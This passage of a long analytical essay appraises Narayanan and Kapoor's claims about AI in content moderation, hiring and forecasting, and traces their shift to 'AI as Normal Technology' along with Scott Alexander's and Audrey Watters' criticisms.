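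For new material, platforms use classification. Human moderators label thousands of posts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model learns the patterns that separate the two groups. It then scores each new post on how likely it is to break the rule. TSPA, a professional association for people who work in moderation, gives the example of a system that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. Lowering either threshold catches more hate speech, but also more innocent posts.

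Most posts break no rules, so even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are hate speech. A classifier that catches 90% of the hate speech and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 9,000 hateful posts and 99,900 innocent ones. The platform can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a post, but then more hate speech gets through.

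A false alarm can do serious damage. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco took photos of his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem, and a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times report, identifies him only as Mark. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account, according to Newser's *Dads Took Medical Pictures of Their Sons, Lost Their Google Accounts Forever*. Google also reported the photos as child sexual abuse material to the police, who investigated and cleared him. Google refused to reverse its decision, so he lost his contacts, emails, photos and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*.

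The photos were new, so no database could have held their fingerprints, and a classifier presumably flagged them based on what they showed, without accounting for why someone had taken them. A model that also used the messages to the doctor might have avoided the mistake, but it would have had to process even more of the family's private correspondence. Google's refusal to restore the account was a separate failure that a better classifier would not have corrected.

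### Zuckerberg's promise and the seven shortcomings

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, did more than anyone to popularise the idea that AI would fix moderation. He mentioned AI about 23 times in a five-hour Senate hearing in April 2018, according to a Washington Post article that the South China Morning Post ran as *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook*. He was more cautious about hate speech. He hoped AI tools would grasp some of its linguistic nuances within five to ten years, according to Quartz's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg says AI will detect hate speech*. Until then, he said in testimony reported by JTA, the error rate would be higher than he was happy with.

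EFF, a digital rights group, noted at the time that Zuckerberg also admitted needing more Burmese speakers. Hate speech on Facebook may have helped promote genocide in Myanmar, and he conceded that such speech is hard to moderate without people who speak the local language. His ten-year forecast about hate speech runs until April 2028, so it is too early to say that it has failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the bigger promise, that AI would take care of moderation as a whole. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that the book gives seven reasons why improvements in AI alone are unlikely to do so. The chapter on social media has seven sections before its recap of these shortcomings:

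| Section of the chapter | The difficulty | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| When Everything Is Taken Out of Context | The same picture or phrase can be innocent or abusive | Yes, if it has access to the context |
| Cultural Incompetence | Slurs, jokes and politics vary between places and languages | Yes |
| AI Excels at Predicting … the Past | Models trained on old decisions cope badly with new events and norms | Yes, if the platform can update it quickly |
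| When AI Goes Up against Human Ingenuity | Users change their wording to avoid detection | Partly, until they change it again |
| A Matter of Life and Death | Some mistakes put people in physical danger | Partly, by making fewer mistakes |
| Now Add Regulation into the Mix | Legal pressure can lead platforms to remove too much | Only a little |
| The Hard Part Is Drawing the Line | People disagree about what the rule should be | Hardly at all |

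Users often evade moderation even when a platform is determined to enforce its rules. Kapoor told Hendrix that communities discussing eating disorders invented slang to get around Facebook's restrictions. A model that can recognize the slang will detect their posts for a while, but this will give them a reason to invent more.

Copyright law shows how regulation can encourage platforms to remove too much. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, platforms can protect themselves from liability by taking down infringing material when the copyright holder complains. Narayanan says that YouTube therefore responds much more readily to copyright holders than to ordinary users whose lawful videos its Content ID software has removed. He fears that other regulation will have the same effect and leave platforms overly sanitised. Better software would reduce wrongful removals, but the company would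 still risk more by leaving a post up than by taking it down.

### Where the line lies

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a deeper difficulty that would remain even if the software made no mistakes. In their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, they wrote that "AI can't make policy, only implement it." A model can learn where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable nudity once moderators have labelled thousands of examples on each side. But people still have to decide where the line should be, and they have to keep reconsidering it as new cases arise.

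Narayanan takes an example from a book by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. Around 2016, a news organisation posted the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, and Facebook took it down. Facebook's policy staff had already discussed that photograph, decided against allowing it and put it in the training materials for moderators. Many people, Narayanan included, had wrongly assumed that a classifier flagged the nudity without accounting for the photograph's historical importance. Facebook had enforced its rule correctly, so the public outcry was about the rule itself.

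Other cases combine the two kinds of difficulty. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of an Instagram post showing homophobic slurs used against Arab LGBTQI+ people. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* cites the case as evidence that cultural nuance is hard to judge even when people deliberate at length. A moderator needs to know Arabic slang to recognise the slurs, and better models can help with that. But it is a question of values whether a platform should let people display slurs to discuss or reclaim them.

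In a report for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Cambridge Consultants makes the related point that context is hard for both people and machines to interpret consistently. A fair test of AI moderation therefore compares it with human moderators, who also make mistakes and disagree with each other.

### Language models as moderators

In a set of exercises for their book, Narayanan and Kapoor said that in 2024 platforms mostly used models built to detect a particular violation, such as hate speech, and that general-purpose language models remained a niche tool. The exercises asked readers which shortcomings of content moderation AI the newer models could reduce. Adoption soon picked up, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it had started using language models to provide a second opinion, as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* recounts.

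By August 2025, AI was taking over from human reviewers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job*. One moderator in the article, given the pseudonym Kevin, had witnessed violence as a child in Nigeria. He took up the work after YouTube recommended videos of attacks by Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. His background is useful because many moderation mistakes come from not knowing the local context.

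Tests have found that automated moderation makes more errors on speech about some groups than on other speech. In 2018 Google's Perspective, a tool for scoring comments, gave "I am a black woman" an 85% chance of being perceived as toxic, according to EFF. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested one traditional moderation service and four designed for generative AI on speech related to nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly suppress this speech than other speech. Their mistakes also followed stereotypes, as they tended to flag posts about disability as self-harm or health risks, and posts about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

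Language models also disagree with one another. *Why AI Models Still Fail Miserably At Detecting Online Hate Speech* describes a study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes in which seven systems reached different verdicts on the same sentences. At least some of them must be wrong by any single standard, but identifying which ones requires choosing a standard. Both studies used models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they do not establish how often current systems make mistakes.

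The EU's Digital Services Act should provide better figures, because it requires platforms to report on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. But if a platform counts an error only when a user appeals and wins, it will miss users who gave up and hateful posts that the software never found. And if it measures accuracy against its own policy, removing the napalm photograph would count as a success. Even a reported error rate of zero would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection.

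Narayanan told Hendrix that software can take over much of the gruelling work now done by tens of thousands of human moderators, many of them in low-income countries. But he thinks people who believe a platform has wrongly censored them deserve a hearing from a human, however accurate the software is. EU law partly requires this, since it forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. Narayanan also argues that companies need staff who look at posts every day, because they are the ones who notice new grey areas that call for new rules.

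EFF likewise recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them. It cites a 2025 declaration by free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional organisations, who warned that AI moderation can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship. The declaration doesn't measure this risk, and human moderators can also remove too much. Narayanan's point about new rules is harder to answer, because a company that dismisses its reviewers may save money for some time before it notices that it is no longer learning from them.

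### A model that reads the rules

Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument assumed that a model learns to distinguish allowed posts from prohibited ones using thousands of labelled examples. A platform can instead give a language model its written policy and a post, and have the model classify whether the post breaks the policy. If the platform changes its rule on, say, nudity in news photographs, it can edit a paragraph of the policy instead of paying people to relabel many old posts. Small platforms with no archive of past decisions can use the same method.

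This considerably weakens the complaint that AI is good only at predicting the past. It also means that moderation no longer has to imitate past human decisions, which is how the authors defined automating judgment. A language model can also help write the policy, for example by finding contradictions in a draft or inventing awkward cases where two versions would give different results. The newsletter's claim that AI "does not and cannot have a role" in the hard part of moderation is therefore too strong.

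The best reply is the napalm photograph, which Facebook's moderators removed under a policy that already covered it. A model that applied the same policy perfectly would also have removed the photograph, and the same people would have been angry. Rewriting the rule to allow nudity in images "of historical importance" would have saved this photograph, but someone would still have to decide which other images are important enough.

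If the platform leaves that decision to a language model, the answer will depend partly on how the developer trained the model. The disagreement among the seven systems suggests that a platform could change what its users may say by switching suppliers, even if its published rules stayed the same.

The reply applies to human moderators as much as to software, since hiring more people would not have settled the argument about the photograph either. It therefore explains why moderation is hard but gives little reason to think that AI is bad at it. The case against predictive AI is quite different, because a hiring tool may fail at the task its vendor advertises. A moderation model can do its task well and still disappoint anyone who believed Zuckerberg, because he had promised a technical solution to what was partly a political disagreement.

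## General-purpose models and the move to "AI as Normal Technology"

The same language model can check posts against a platform's policy, write a cover letter, score a job applicant and estimate who will win an election. This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as several loosely related technologies, because a company can now do all four jobs with one model from one supplier.

Some recruiters already use language models to screen people. In September 2025 LinkedIn made its Hiring Assistant available in English worldwide. It uses language models to draft messages to candidates and to assess applicants against an employer's requirements. A recruiter who likes the messages may well trust the assessments too, but a well-written message is not evidence that the recommended applicants will be good at the work. The inference is still more reasonable than trusting a hiring tool because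 AlphaGo won at Go, since drafting messages and assessing applicants both require the software to interpret a CV.

### Sorting uses instead of technologies

A defender of the book can reply that the limits come from the task rather than the model, so the three categories still hold as a way to classify uses of AI.

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to rate a nurse's application from 1 to 10. The model might check whether the nurse has the required licence, which anybody can verify. It might automate judgment by imitating how the hospital's recruiters would rate the application. Or it might predict how well the nurse will do in the first year. The hospital gets a number in each case and may not know which of these tasks produced it.

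Older hiring tools were easier to check. A developer who trains a model to predict job performance has to choose a measure of performance and collect data on past employees, and an auditor can ask to see both. An employer can get a score from a general-purpose model without anyone having collected such data.

If the task sets the limit, a language model should do about as well as older methods when both have the same information. That roughly matches the Dutch contest to predict births, where a fine-tuned language model finished slightly behind a conventional set of decision trees. But in Wolfram's study of British children, a language model extracted useful information from childhood essays that a standard regression could not have used. The limit therefore depends on the information a model can use as well as on the task, and a new kind of model can sometimes use more.

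| Use | How to find out whether it works | What a general-purpose model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | The sender reads it | The letter is much better |
| Moderating a post | People compare the decision with the policy | The platform needs a written policy instead of thousands of labelled posts |
| Scoring an applicant | The employer follows up the people it hires, but learns nothing about those it rejects | The software can read CVs and essays |
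| Forecasting an election | Everybody waits for the result | The software can research a question in minutes |

The middle column of the taxonomy holds up best, because a new model can change how well software does each job but largely doesn't change how the results are checked. The claim that success in one kind of AI is no evidence for another is too strong, since a model that reads well has an advantage in all four rows. The size of that advantage still has to be tested separately for each row.

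### Four stages from a method to its effects

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe current AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and argue that people should treat it as one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI is minor. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually conceived, and they think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs.

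The essay's framework separates the development of AI from its diffusion, or spread through society, and divides each into two stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates them with programming:

- **Invention.** Researchers develop large language models that can write code. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure what the models can do.
- **Innovation.** A company builds a code editor around such a model. To find out whether the editor is useful, researchers can compare what people achieve with and without it.
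- **Early adoption.** Individuals start making simple apps with the editor. Surveys show how many people do so and how often.
- **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and habits change. Narayanan's example is "extreme personalization", which presumably means people having software made for their own needs instead of all buying the same package. Economic statistics would eventually register the effect.

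Each stage is slowed by a different obstacle. Researchers crowd into fashionable ideas. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to be sold as a product. Users need time to learn, and institutions need even longer. The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. Self-driving cars took over two decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to improve them, and safety required them to expand that experience gradually.

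Much of this comes from the book. Narayanan and Kapoor had long argued that a capability is not the same as a useful product, and the slides note that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The essay also reuses the example of Epic's sepsis tool, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but failed in hospitals, to show that products have to be tested where people use them. Many of the limits the book described also came from outside the software, such as a platform's incentives or a court's choice of what to do with a risk score.

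Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that safety concerns and regulation slow the spread of AI in high-stakes work. The book's account of hiring fits this less well, because employers buy personality scores that nobody has validated, either because vendors fool them or because they do not care. The two accounts can both be true, since the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices and no comparable body approves most hiring software before employers use it. But if slow adoption depends on somebody enforcing caution, an unregulated employer can adopt a bad tool as quickly as a good one.

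### A claim about the whole umbrella

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They explained that they deliberately left "a" out of the title because their view covers everything people call AI and does not depend on language models or any other kind of AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" mostly addresses a different question from *AI Snake Oil*, although its general treatment of AI looks like a reversal of the book's warning about using one word for many technologies. The book is about whether a particular product works, while the essay is about how any technology that does work comes to affect society. A general account of that process is consistent with judging products separately. The essay also keeps some distinctions, since it analyses highly consequential tasks separately from less consequential ones.

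The claim is so broad that it is less informative. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the idea that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many opportunities to shape the results. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and it may well hold for both chatbots and risk scores. Their prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy is much stronger. It could be right about hospitals and wrong about software companies, so it needs the kind of case-by-case evidence they called for in the book.

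The policy advice poses a more serious problem. In one of his slides, Narayanan urges governments to promote the diffusion of AI rather than innovation. That is sensible advice for a tool that transcribes doctors' notes but terrible advice for one that rates personality from a thirty-second video. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people should presume such systems illegitimate. A government therefore still has to judge the kinds of AI separately before it decides which to spread.

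### Alexander's criticism

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI diffuses slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited as evidence about 50 systems that predict individuals' futures. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

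Alexander replies that these systems are outdated. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious institutions.

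Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that such figures combine trivial and serious uses. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The 12% probably measures something different from a figure for clinical decisions, which include much more than diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that nearly a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day.

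That last example supports both sides. The guide adds that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to use one. So the gap between a model and a usable product was real, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain, but one product update closed much of it without users having to change their habits. Alexander's point also matters for the book, because if a manager privately asks a chatbot which of two employees is more likely to quit, there is no vendor to audit and perhaps no record of the prediction.

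### Forecasting as a test

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in such forecasts was irreducible because chance affects the events, and that people were already close to the limit of accuracy. In chess, by contrast, calculating faster gives a machine a decisive advantage.

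Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. He argues that an observer in the 1980s would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, and later found better ways to combine their judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never considered human ability biologically fixed. People improve with better data, training and tools, including AI, so advances in AI can improve both human and AI forecasts.

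This reply makes the prediction harder to test. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and a team that copied the best AI forecast would never fall behind it. The comparison is informative only if the humans use only simple tools, as the original wording suggests.

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. Most consist of a general-purpose model and a program that guides it through research. Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. In the spring, people took the top two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of an AI system winning the summer Cup at 15%. In September, AI systems took first and second place, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting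 on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had cautioned while the Cup was under way that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict contests. With about fifty questions and many entrants, the winner also needs some luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) nevertheless concluded that AI was now close to top human performance.

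A separate Metaculus comparison matched the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters against those of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so the tie applies only to the best systems.

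A third comparison is harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Wilson's comparison avoids that problem because the two teams competed in the same season.

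None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, since a tie is compatible with it. The Cup is also weaker evidence against them than it first appears, because they were thinking particularly of teams. But bots closed a gap of about 20 points in roughly a year, and two close seasons are too few to tell whether they have reached a limit or are about to pass the professionals. Alexander, who has found no decisive refutation of the prediction, expected in July to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

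The results do count against broader pessimism about forecasting. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor traces the *AI Snake Oil* project to his doctoral research, which included finding serious errors in published models of civil war. In an article about the 2025 essay, Prospect listed rare political events, such as revolutions, among the things Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would probably remain bad at predicting. An average over dozens of ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well AI can predict revolutions, but it shows that a general-purpose model can forecast public events about as well as specialists.

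### Why an election is not a job applicant

This success does not automatically carry over to predictions about one person's life. Public events leave a large public record. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. But an employer usually has a CV and perhaps a short interview, and a system that searched more widely might have to intrude on the applicant's private life.

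Everybody learns who won an election, so forecasters who use bad methods lose points. An employer who rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether that was a mistake. A Metaculus forecast also rarely affects the event it predicts, whereas a low score from a hiring tool can keep an applicant from getting the job.

Hiring raises a further problem because it depends on a conditional question, namely how an applicant would do if hired. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats AI's ability to answer such questions as unproven. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters.

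Better access to information could narrow the difference. Alexander imagines asking an AI whether to marry somebody, giving it the couple's texts and emails, and being told they have an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. Even if the AI had a good record on elections, researchers checking such forecasts would need to follow many couples for five years and see whether about 85 of every 100 given that chance divorced.

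### Objections to the word "normal"

The education writer Audrey Watters criticised the essay from the opposite side to Alexander. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given in November, Watters (2026) asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". Watters denies that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that society may have got used to the fraud. Watters also argues that calling AI normal places it in a familiar story in which technology always moves towards progress. Citing the historian David Noble, Watters argues that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation, and that posing as neutral agents of progress protected scientists' work from political scrutiny.

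Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. The book applied "snake oil" only to products that do not work, as Watters acknowledges, so calling AI in general "normal technology" does not retract that label. Watters also takes "normal" to mean mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

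In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticised people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself and so stand in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress". Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI, and they may be right about both. But people can oppose a technology because of who will own it or whose work it will replace, and evidence that it works does not address those objections.

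### The 2026 position

Narayanan and Kapoor now present themselves as neither sceptics nor prophets. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution. He defended keeping the normal technology framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He expected jobs to change radically but thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The title of his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), echoes the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects depend less on intelligence than on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings.

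The November piece announced a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, while the speed of human and organisational change limits the effects. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient.

The book's three categories do not appear in the keynote's three main arguments or the November piece's four theses. Kapoor and colleagues instead describe a growing gap between tasks with easily verifiable results, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

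This distinction is closer to Narayanan's 2019 question about correct answers than to the book's three kinds of AI, and it suits models that do many jobs. But the applicant's score doesn't clearly fit, because an employer can verify it only in part and only after months or years.
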